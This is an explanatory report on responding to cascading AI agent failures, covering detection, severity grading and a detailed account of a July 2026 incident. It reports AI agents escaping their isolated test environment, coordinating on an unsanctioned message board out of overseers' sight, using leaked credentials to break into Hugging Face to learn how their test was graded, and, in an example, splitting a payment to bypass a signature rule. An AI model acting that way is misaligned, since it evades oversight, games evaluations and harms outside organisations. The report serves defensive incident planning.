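# Incident response for cascading AI agent failures: notification deadlines, suspension procedures, evidence and fallback controls

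## What an agent cascade is and what a response plan covers

An AI agent is an AI model with software and tools that let it take actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and have begun to connect them so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. An agent cascade is a failure that starts in one agent, tool or data source and spreads to other agents or systems through messages, shared memory or delegated tasks. It can reach bank accounts, suppliers or public websites before a person notices. In an incident response plan, an organisation decides beforehand who may stop the agents, which records to save, whom to tell and how the work goes on in the meantime.

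### Agents, tools and orchestrators

Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The loop lets an agent, unlike a fixed script, try something else when its first attempt fails. A tool is software that the model can call to do something beyond writing text, such as reading a file, searching a database or sending a payment.

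An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides work among other agents and passes messages between them. Each piece of work it hands out is a delegated task, which usually comes with the permissions needed to do it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agents receiving these tasks generally cannot see the whole job. When the orchestrator divides the job badly, every agent below it works from that mistake.

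### A wrong price, step by step

Suppose a factory uses 5,000 rubber seals a month and pays $12 for each. An orchestrator has split the job of keeping them in stock among three agents.

1. A decimal point slips in one supplier's price file, which now lists the seal at $1.20. The purchasing agent reads the file, stores a note in shared memory that this supplier is 90% cheaper than the rest, and sends the same finding to the planning agent.
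2. The planning agent calculates that it pays to stock up. It cancels the open orders with two other suppliers and orders 40,000 seals, eight months' supply, for $48,000.
3. The payment agent checks the order. The supplier is on the factory's list, the order came from the planning agent, and the sum is below the $50,000 at which a person has to sign. It pays.

At the true price, $48,000 buys 4,000 seals. The factory has less than a month's supply on the way and no other order open. Somebody then corrects the price file, but the note in shared memory still gives the old price, and the next round of planning uses that figure.

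Only the price file was wrong. The payment agent had a rule about the size of the payment but none about the price, and nobody had assigned any agent to check whether a 90% discount was plausible. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe a similar case in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a bar chart as "105K". One agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, another rearranges the factory's schedule, and a third books trucks and warehouse space in three states. They attribute the spread to the receiving agents, which typically accept a flawed input as valid where a human colleague might have questioned it.

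*Cascading Failures*, a training page from the security company Snyk, adds two mechanisms. In its example, a faulty data feed shows busy servers running at 3% to 8% of capacity when the real figure is 30% to 80%. A planning agent proposes shrinking the system, a deployment agent shrinks it, and a security agent finds no rule against doing so. The deployment agent has treated the planning agent's authority to propose a change as proof that the data behind the change were right. A monitoring agent then counts fewer alerts and reports success, although the alerts have stopped only because the parts that would have raised them no longer work. That report is stored in memory and supports the next round of cuts. The seals, the bar chart and the servers are all invented examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs.

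OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, classifies this as "cascading failures" (ASI08). Snyk explains that a failure falls in this category because of how it spreads, regardless of how it starts. A poisoned memory entry or forged message that harms only one agent belongs in another category.

### Failures that resemble a cascade

A single agent's error stays where it arose. If a human buyer recognizes the $1.20 as a mistake, the factory only has to correct one file and check one agent.

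Several agents can also fail at the same time without passing anything to each other. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. In their example, a bank's five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, miss the same new scheme, and the agents' agreement looks like confirmation. Cutting the links between the agents would not help, because the fault did not spread through them. The bank has to withdraw or replace the model. A shared model can also contribute to a true cascade, because an agent with the same blind spot as the sender is less likely to catch the sender's error.

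An agent cascade can continue while every agent is busy and every dashboard shows normal status, whereas an ordinary outage stops a server or network and the work that depends on it, usually visibly. Agents also write their own conclusions into memory and plan from them later, so a responder has more places to search for bad state. Snyk holds that persistent memory distinguishes agent cascades from older ones, in which restoring the system also removes the bad state. That claim is too strong, because a conventional database also keeps a wrong price after a restart.

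The 2025 report names six failure modes of multi-agent systems. Besides cascading reliability failures (the bar chart) and monoculture collapse, they are:

- Inter-agent communication failures. An agent that manages a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements tells residents that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
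- Conformity bias: agents repeat and reinforce a weak claim until it looks like a consensus.
- Deficient theory of mind, in which an agent acts on a wrong picture of what the others know or will do. One agent orders stock for a forecast 300% rise in demand while another raises the price by 250% and kills the demand.
- Mixed motive dynamics. An agent that must keep shelves full works against one that must save cash. When the second demands approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into lots of $9,999.

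All of these assume that one organisation controls every agent. In their 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues add two settings where no single organisation does: a shared platform with agreed rules, and the open internet. For example, if the supplier's price file came from the supplier's own agent, the factory could stop its own three agents after a failure but not the supplier's.

### The general response cycle

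Incident response is much older than AI agents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), known to practitioners as SP 800-61r3, sets out the cycle that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends. Three of its six functions belong to ordinary risk management before an incident: "Govern" (setting policy and responsibilities), "Identify" (knowing the organisation's risks) and "Protect" (putting safeguards in place). The other three, "Detect", "Respond" and "Recover", are the response itself. Lessons learned at any time inform all six. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases with the lessons at the end. That suited a period when incidents were rare and recovery took a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

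Nelson and colleagues leave out most technical procedure, which they say changes too fast for a fixed document. But they do say that an incident policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that a contract with an outside provider should settle whether the provider may switch off a service without the customer's approval. Both points apply directly to agents, since the model, the tools and the orchestrator may come from different firms.

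The guide's account of an incident fits agent cascades less well. It uses a definition from US law, under which a cybersecurity incident is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without lawful authority", or one that violates law, security policies or acceptable use policies. All seven of its examples involve an attacker. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists an update of the guide, SP 800-61, among the areas for future work.

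### What the October 2026 practices add

In 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the first federal guidance on incidents that agents themselves cause. It groups ten practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff. |
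| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Gather evidence, keep it and analyse it. 6. Limit the harm and stop what the agents should not be doing. |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment holds, and tighten it, before agents run again. |
| Report | 8. Work with the parties affected. 9. Inform the government. 10. Make information public. |

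Most of this follows SP 800-61r3, with some changes of emphasis. Reporting becomes a separate stage, whereas the older guide spreads it over detection, response and recovery. The monitors need checking as well as the agents. Under the first practice, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to confine communication between agents to intended channels, to build ways to block or end agent activity quickly, and to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weak points in the system around them.

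The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where nearly everyone else writes AI. The term is new in official use. The opening slides at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 were still titled "AI Incident Management", but by November NIST was calling the event a workshop on "SI Incident Management". The agencies' definition of an SI agent covers a generative model with software that gives it tools and lets it act on its own towards a goal. That would include the factory's payment agent. The definition doesn't require abilities far beyond a human's, which "superintelligence" usually implies elsewhere.

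The practices are voluntary, and the agencies address them mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the agencies' particular concern with models before release and models with reduced safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments for AI models. For companies that merely use agents, such as the factory, the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply". Voluntary guidance can still become a standard that companies are held to. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, argued in June, before these practices appeared, that courts, insurers and federal buyers tend to adopt NIST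 standards as the measure of reasonable care.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies therefore exclude acts that result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an agent reads, or from a hidden trigger that someone deliberately built into the model. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target.

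### One cascade, four possible labels

The wrong price can fall outside both definitions. A clerk misplaced the decimal point, every agent stayed within its permissions, and nobody broke a rule or broke into a system. The factory's loss of its seal supply is therefore neither a control incident nor a cybersecurity incident. If an intruder had altered the price file, the three agents' actions and the loss would be the same, but the event would be a cybersecurity incident. It would still not be a control incident, because no agent exceeded its limits. If the intruder had hidden a command in the file to ignore those limits, the agencies would count the resulting acts as instructed.

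In a second example, the order comes to $60,000, which is large enough to need a signature. The payment agent splits it into two payments of $30,000 and sends both. This is a control incident because the agent bypassed the signature requirement without being told to, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If the agent also uses a password it has found to enter the supplier's computers and push the order through, the event is also a cybersecurity incident, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

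In the first hour of a response, nobody may know whether a clerk or an intruder moved the decimal point. A plan should therefore have responders stop the payments before they classify the incident. The classification matters later, when lawyers work out which notices are due under laws that have their own definitions.

### The authorised agent that causes harm

Companies that build agents had raised this problem with NIST before the October practices appeared. In a filing of 9 March 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, argued that existing definitions assume either an outside attacker or a person who misuses the system on purpose. They have no place for an agent that works properly, holds valid permissions and does harm anyway. The filing gives three cases:

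- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets, when the user meant only the emails that belonged to both.
- An agent without access to email gets a message across by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information.

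Anthropic argued that "without lawful authority" fits none of these, because the user had granted the access that the agent used. The test of confidentiality, integrity and availability does not fit well either, since it concerns the state of data and the harm often comes from an action. In the salary case, the agent read only documents it was allowed to read. Microsoft made the same objection, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, who reviewed the filings.

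The argument is sound for the first half of the legal definition and weaker for the second. An agent that breaks a written security or acceptable use policy has arguably caused an incident, whatever its permissions were. But written policies don't cover routes that nobody foresaw. The October definition also covers implicit limits, so the calendar message and the deduced salaries could now count as control incidents if they were significant enough. The deleted emails probably could not, because the agent misread a request and didn't override any limit, which makes the case similar to the accidental price.

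NIST has sketched a category that might cover both. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* to separate attacks on AI systems from "AI-induced incidents", in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. They also suggested that NIST might limit the second category to harms such as those to national security and public safety, which might exclude a shortage of rubber seals.

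### The questions a plan must answer

Since no official definition catches every cascade, an organisation has to write its plan around what the agents are doing and what harm may follow. The plan should answer these questions:

- How do staff recognise a cascade, grade its severity and declare an incident?
- Who may order a suspension, and how far may it go? Suspension means withdrawing some or all of an agent's ability to act, from blocking one tool to ending every running copy. Its aim is containment: stopping the failure from spreading further, whether or not anyone has removed the cause.
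- What evidence must staff save? The core of it is the message log, the record of what agents sent to each other, to tools and to people, with times and identities. It needs a chain of custody, which records who held the evidence, when, and how they showed that nobody had altered it.
- What does the work meanwhile? A fallback control is the person, fixed program or simpler system that takes over a task. Where none exists, the process needs a safe state in which staff can leave it without causing harm, such as a closed valve or a halted payment queue.
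- Which authorities must the organisation notify, and when does each notification clock start? The clock is the time allowed for a notice, counted from an event that the rule defines, such as discovery.
- What do staff, affected organisations and the public need to hear, and from whom?
- Who decides that the agents may run again, and how does the organisation rehearse all this before it needs it?

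## Detecting a cascade, grading its severity and declaring an incident

Agents keep running until somebody decides that something is wrong. In the factory with the mispriced seals, the planning agent may place orders and the payment agent may make payments while staff are still trying to explain an odd figure on a screen. A plan can shorten both the time it takes someone to notice a signal and the time it then takes someone with authority to act on it.

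### Signals of a spreading failure

A monitor that checks only each agent's finished work will miss much of what passes between agents. One useful signal is an unauthorized message. Such messages are easy to define if the operator follows the advice of NIST, NSA and CISA and confines agents to intended channels. For example, if the payment agent may take orders only from the planning agent, a message to it from anywhere else is worth checking, whatever it contains.

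Agents may communicate through channels other than the intended ones. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one coding tool's default settings, two containers, which are meant to keep programs apart, shared a network. The researchers placed three freshly generated markers in one container and read all three from the other. A monitor on the official message channel would have recorded none of this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also used an unsanctioned message board.

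The same error in several agents is a stronger sign, but a text search finds only exact repetitions. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if it states the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. By that test, the order for 40,000 seals carries the wrong price even if "$1.20" appears nowhere in it. Staff who find a bad value therefore have to look for decisions that depend on it as well as repetitions of it.

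Agreement between agents can also hide an error. A 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The warning sign was that the file had no source, which is why Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with who created them and what evidence they were based on.

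Loops are easier to spot. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents had to work with others that held separate files and permissions. Some agents kept asking for a document after the other agent had replied that it was unavailable, and in growing teams this could turn into an endless round of enquiries. The messaging systems could not tell a request still in progress from a deadlock. A simple rule can detect these loops, such as an alert when an agent sends the same request three times without receiving anything new.

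Loops and agents that launch further agents also drive up tool calls and cost. Reid and colleagues suggest ceilings on the number of subordinate agents, the rate of calls and the use of resources. An alert just below each ceiling gives staff time to investigate before the work stops. Calls per completed order are a better measure than total calls, which also rise on a busy day. But the seal cascade would not trigger any of these alerts, because each of the three agents did one ordinary job.

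A supplier whose orders the planning agent cancelled may well be the first to notice that cascade. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to create a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. These reports should go to a person on duty, because they may never reach anyone if one of the suspected agents sorts the incoming mail.

### Why every agent can look normal

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but no single component appears to have failed.

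Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action, and ran four models through them. On normal tasks, the agents did harm in 0% to 5% of cases. The researchers then gave each agent a record of unsafe work already in progress and told it to continue. Harm rose to between 40% and 95%, 5 to 45 percentage points more than when they asked for the same harmful act directly. An agent may therefore pass a test on normal tasks, and even refuse a harmful request, but still continue unsafe work that another agent has started. The unsafe records came from a modified model and the researchers inserted them by hand, so the experiment shows how susceptible an agent is once exposed, but not that unsafe behavior would spread between agents unaided.

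Agents also do little to check one another's work. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, though some agents did repeat calculations. They also found that scoring the final result could credit a completed task but miss failures of coordination and checking along the way.

Human reviewers do not reliably catch errors that monitoring misses. Reid and colleagues point out that agents produce work faster than people can examine it, and that repeated approval requests wear down reviewers' attention until they respond by reflex. They recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and having managers regularly add known errors to the queue to count how many the reviewers catch. Each handoff also needs its own check, by a fixed rule or a separate model. A rule that holds any order priced more than 50% below the last price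 paid would have stopped the seal order without assessing whether any agent was healthy.

When an alarm sounds, the agent with the most obvious error may have received that error from another agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find the source. They disabled one agent's function, measured how far each agent's work had deteriorated, and subtracted the part that could be explained by deterioration in the agents before it. The agent with the largest remainder is the suspected source. This method identified the right agent in 77% of cases, against 43% when they only compared each agent with its normal performance, and the false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. The method requires measurements of the healthy system, which an organisation has to collect before anything goes wrong.

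### How far errors travel in experiments

Xie and colleagues tested teams of agents built with six widely used frameworks. They planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks every agent did, including in teams that had a reviewer. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the workers, an error planted in the central agent spread to the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

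Those results are close to a worst case, because models are trained to obey standing instructions. In a separate test, the researchers inserted false claims through ordinary messages. Claims without any appeal to authority mostly failed to reach the final result. When the researchers added phrases such as "per company policy", the claims succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Errors that appear to come from an authority, such as one in a supplier's official price file, are therefore a greater concern.

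Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer, not how many agents had taken in the error. They tested six types of agent team, using three open Qwen models, on questions that require facts from several documents. False information cut average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points when every agent that read the shared input received it, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent did. In the worst case they single out, the accuracy of a team of densely connected agents fell from 38% to 8%. The number of agents that read a bad source directly can therefore matter more than how the agents interact afterwards, so a shared file needs as much monitoring as an orchestrator.

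Some teams of agents reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents in which each agent revised the answers before it. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions removed some correct content too. The result probably differs from the other experiments because these agents had to improve an earlier answer, whereas the factory's planning agent has to act on one.

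Errors can also spread between agents that never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated workplaces in which each person has a separate AI assistant and only the people exchange documents. A single poisoned document led to attacks that reached 60% to 80% of the assistants in the larger simulations, through chains of up to eight handovers. The researchers had tuned the attack to spread this way, and an outside server renewed its text at each step, advantages that an accidental error lacks. Even so, responders who cut the links between agents would not stop a failure that employees pass on as attachments.

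### The arithmetic of delay

A simple model shows how these differences affect response time. Suppose each affected agent contacts *k* others in one working cycle, and each contact passes on the failure with probability *p*. Each affected agent then affects *R* = *kp* more agents on average. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses this model, which epidemiologists call a branching process, for the early phase of spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) gives an equivalent rule of thumb, that an idea tends to spread exponentially among agents if each interacts with more than 1/*p* others.

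Starting from one agent, the first cycle adds *R* agents, the second *R*², and so on. The total after *n* cycles is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ⁿ = (*R*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(*R* − 1),

as long as *R* is not exactly 1, in which case the total is *n* + 1. With cycles of five minutes, the totals are:

| *R* | After 10 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
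| 2 | 7 | 127 | 8,191 |
| 3 | 13 | 1,093 | 797,161 |

At *R* = 2, a duty engineer who spots the problem after 20 minutes faces 31 affected agents. If the engineer then waits ten minutes for a manager's approval, the number rises to 127. At *R* = 0.5 the same wait hardly matters because the failure is dying out. Nobody will know *R* in the first minutes of a real incident, but staff can count affected agents twice, one cycle apart, and see whether the number of new ones is growing.

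The formula overstates the later stages because it assumes an unlimited number of agents. Suppose a firm has 50 agents, and contact with one that already has the error has no effect. With *R* = 2, about 7 agents still have the error after ten minutes, but after thirty minutes the total is about 40 instead of 127. The two calculations agree in the early minutes, which is also when quick action prevents the most spread.

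An average also hides uneven connections. On a forum that every agent reads, *k* equals the number of agents minus one, so *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* warns that cutting *p* to a tenth achieves nothing if *k* grows tenfold. In the experiments with central agents and workers, one *R* for the whole team would describe neither group. If several agents read the same bad file at once, the count starts at several instead of one.

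The formula also leaves out agents that drop the error. Xie and colleagues include them in their model, where an error grows at first if *βρ* > *δ*. Here *β* is the chance that one agent passes the error to another in a round, *ρ* measures how strongly the network of agents feeds back on itself, and *δ* is the share of affected agents that recover per round. When they fitted the model to their experiments, *β* was between 0.37 and 0.92 and *δ* between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never recovered by themselves. A strictly one-way chain never meets the condition, because its *ρ* is zero, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

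### A severity scale

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance, for near misses as well as control incidents. They name the kind of action and its effect on internal or external systems as factors, but leave the scores to future work, so each organisation must draw up its own scale. The scale below is an example, in which an incident takes the highest level it reaches in any row.

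| | Level 1: watch | Level 2: limited | Level 3: serious | Level 4: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents affected** | One | Several in one workflow | Several workflows, or an orchestrator | A number that nobody can establish |
| **Reach** | The agent's own workspace | Internal records or systems | A payment, order or message has gone outside | Agents have entered or changed another organisation's systems |
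| **Reversibility** | Staff can undo it in minutes | Staff can undo it within a day | Undoing it costs money or needs an outsider's consent | A serious loss that nobody can undo |
| **Danger to people** | None | None | Possible if the failure continues | Injury has occurred or is imminent |
| **Spread** | Stopped, cause known | Stopped, cause unknown | Continuing or unknown | Continuing after an attempt to contain it |

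The seal cascade affects three agents in one workflow, which alone would put it at level 2. It belongs at level 3 because a payment has left the company and the wrong note in shared memory may still be influencing other decisions. A single agent that opens the wrong valve beside a worker would be at level 4, even though counting agents alone would rank it below the seal cascade.

Microsoft's *Establish incident response and post-mortem processes*, a training page, offers a published scale for comparison. It describes a fictional retailer, Adventure Works, whose customer service runs on several agents. Its four levels run from P1, the most urgent, to P4:

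- **P1:** customers cannot check out or log in, or the firm has lost data. An incident commander takes charge within five minutes.
- **P2:** the service works badly, for example because more than 10% of the agents' outputs are wrong. Engineers have 30 minutes to reach a diagnosis.
- **P3:** one agent performs poorly or a minor feature fails. The team fixes it within the next business day.
- **P4:** a warning sign, such as a model's confidence falling over several days, has not yet affected customers.

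Any plan can borrow two strengths of the scale. Each level has a response time, and staff who are unsure are to choose the higher level, since downgrading later is safer than starting late. The scale is less suited to cascades because it grades mostly by what customers experience. No customer would notice the seal cascade until the factory ran out of seals. The page has no criterion for harm to other organisations or for physical danger. Its triage questions cover whether the problem is growing or stable, but the definitions of the levels don't include this. At *R* = 2, the half hour that P2 allows for a diagnosis is enough for one affected agent to become 127.

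### Who may declare an incident

Microsoft has the engineer on call assess the impact and set the initial severity level. For P1 and P2 incidents, three people then take separate roles. The incident commander coordinates, approves or rejects proposed fixes and keeps the timeline, but does not debug. The technical lead investigates and repairs. The communications lead informs managers and customers. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety team, similarly advises the person in charge to be the "single-threaded owner", someone with no other job during the incident.

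Assigning an incident commander does not by itself settle who can make each decision. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a new version of a pricing agent's model corrupts prices, and about 1,450 customers run into errors at checkout. Monitoring catches the problem within two minutes, but according to the later review, the commander was not sure who had the authority to restore the old model. A plan should name that person, and a deputy, for every hour of the week.

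Whoever is on duty should be able to declare a cascade incident without a manager's approval. Any employee should be able to raise the alarm, and some conditions, such as a payment agent contacting an unknown address, can trigger a declaration automatically. Downgrading or closing an incident can require the commander's approval, because a delay in doing so does much less harm than a delay in declaring one. No agent should be able to cancel an alarm, since it may be acting on the same error that set the alarm off.

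Declaring an incident is worthwhile when the probability of a real cascade exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of a false alarm and *L* is the loss that an early declaration would prevent if the cascade is real. If halting the factory's payments for an hour costs $2,000 and an early declaration would prevent a $48,000 loss, the threshold is 2,000/50,000, or 4%, so the person on duty needs only a suspicion to declare.

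The weakness of this argument is that staff who declared every time the probability was 4% would raise 24 false alarms for each real cascade. After a dozen false alarms, people may stop responding. False alarms can also cost far more than $2,000. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an AI incident reaches may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. In a hospital or a power grid, a needless shutdown can itself endanger people.

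The person on duty should first declare only a *suspected* cascade. This declaration permits a narrow, reversible step, such as holding outgoing payments, and lapses after perhaps 30 minutes unless the commander confirms it. These limits keep *C* low, so declaring on suspicion remains sensible. Stronger measures need stronger evidence, except where people are in danger or something irreversible is about to happen. Managers should count false alarms and adjust the triggers, but never penalise a person who declared in good faith.

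### Five times to record

Every plan should require staff to record five timestamps, to the minute and in a single time zone. In the example, a supplier phones the factory about its cancelled order.

| Time | Definition | The seal cascade |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | The first wrong input or action | 9:00, the price file lists $1.20 |
| **Detection** | A person or monitor first registers a signal, whether or not anyone understands it | 9:40, the supplier rings |
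| **Declaration** | Someone with authority declares a suspected or confirmed incident | 9:50, the duty engineer declares |
| **Containment** | The failure can no longer spread, and staff have checked that it cannot | 10:05, staff have halted the agents and removed the note from shared memory |
| **Notification** | A notice goes out, with a separate entry for each recipient | 10:30, the factory tells its bank |

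Investigators usually have to estimate when the cascade started and revise the estimate as they work backwards through the records. Staff can easily record detection too late. If the supplier rang at 9:40 and an engineer understood the problem at 9:50, they should record detection at 9:40. Otherwise the record would leave out the ten minutes when the factory had the information but did not act. The time when someone pressed a button is not enough to establish containment, because the note in shared memory could have restarted the cascade. Laws define "discovery" differently, so staff should record what they knew at each time and let lawyers decide what counts as discovery.

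The gaps between the times show where to improve. Forty minutes from start to detection points to weak monitoring, while ten minutes from detection to declaration may mean it is unclear who has the authority to declare an incident. Microsoft's fictional retailer aims to detect its most severe incidents within five minutes on average and resolve them within an hour. In practice, detection can take far longer. The Medicare breach of June 2026 took 54 days to detect.

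## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the response to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring first raised an alarm eight days after the break-in began, and staff took another day to realise that the attackers were their own agents. This is the best documented agent cascade so far, because both companies have published detailed timelines and an outside evaluator has studied the agents' messages and reasoning. All times below are in UTC.

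### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI says it ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. The agents later discussed tasks with each other, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

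The figures for the scale of the attack come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release ran about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

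METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored. They already had a way to work out the answers, but they believed a grader would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's report shows that the behaviour began two months before the attack:

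- **12 May.** During a training run, an agent left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to add their own.
- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet from environments that should have prevented it. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. In an unrelated experiment that day, agents used publicly exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.
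- **27 June.** A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- **4 and 5 July.** Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server. Staff opened a security incident, found that an intruder had gained administrator control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
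- **6 July.** Staff brought a rebuilt server online, which also erased the messages. OpenAI reported a flaw in the server's software to its developer, JFrog.
- **7 July.** The cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

### The attack, 8 to 13 July

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and set up a new message board that day. METR found that 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message and 76 within six hours. More agents joined after OpenAI, which did not know about the cascade, launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

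On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and shared them with the other agents. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's own production systems. They first ran commands there at 16:07, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers that work as one). More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part, though perhaps only briefly in some cases. Others refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some that called the attack unethical.

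By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, Hugging Face found that agents had read five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no changes to the models, datasets and software packages that its customers use.

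The attack ended in two steps, and OpenAI's incident responders played no part in either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them but doesn't know which, and OpenAI's table of key events doesn't list the stoppage. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face also contacted Modal, a cloud provider, to have the agents locked out of a customer's application they had been using as a base. Agents remained active within OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

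### How long the intrusion lasted

Press reports disagree on how long the intrusion lasted. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that an agent was inside the company for two and a half days before it carried out more than 17,600 actions. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* puts the time before detection at about three days. Other accounts give the dates as 9 to 13 July.

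According to Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, the roughly 17,600 actions that its investigators recovered span about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That span includes the agents' preparations elsewhere before they reached Hugging Face. The agents were "inside our infrastructure" for roughly two and a half days, according to a passage from the timeline quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

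OpenAI's report supports the shorter figure for the intrusion itself, about two and a half days within a campaign of four and a half. The first disclosure of confidential data was at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last recorded action came 57 hours and 36 minutes later. Counting from the discovery of the users' credentials on 10 July would add 19 hours. The Examiner's account has the order wrong, since most of the 17,600 actions took place during the intrusion. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of them from 11 July alone.

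### Who noticed, and who told whom

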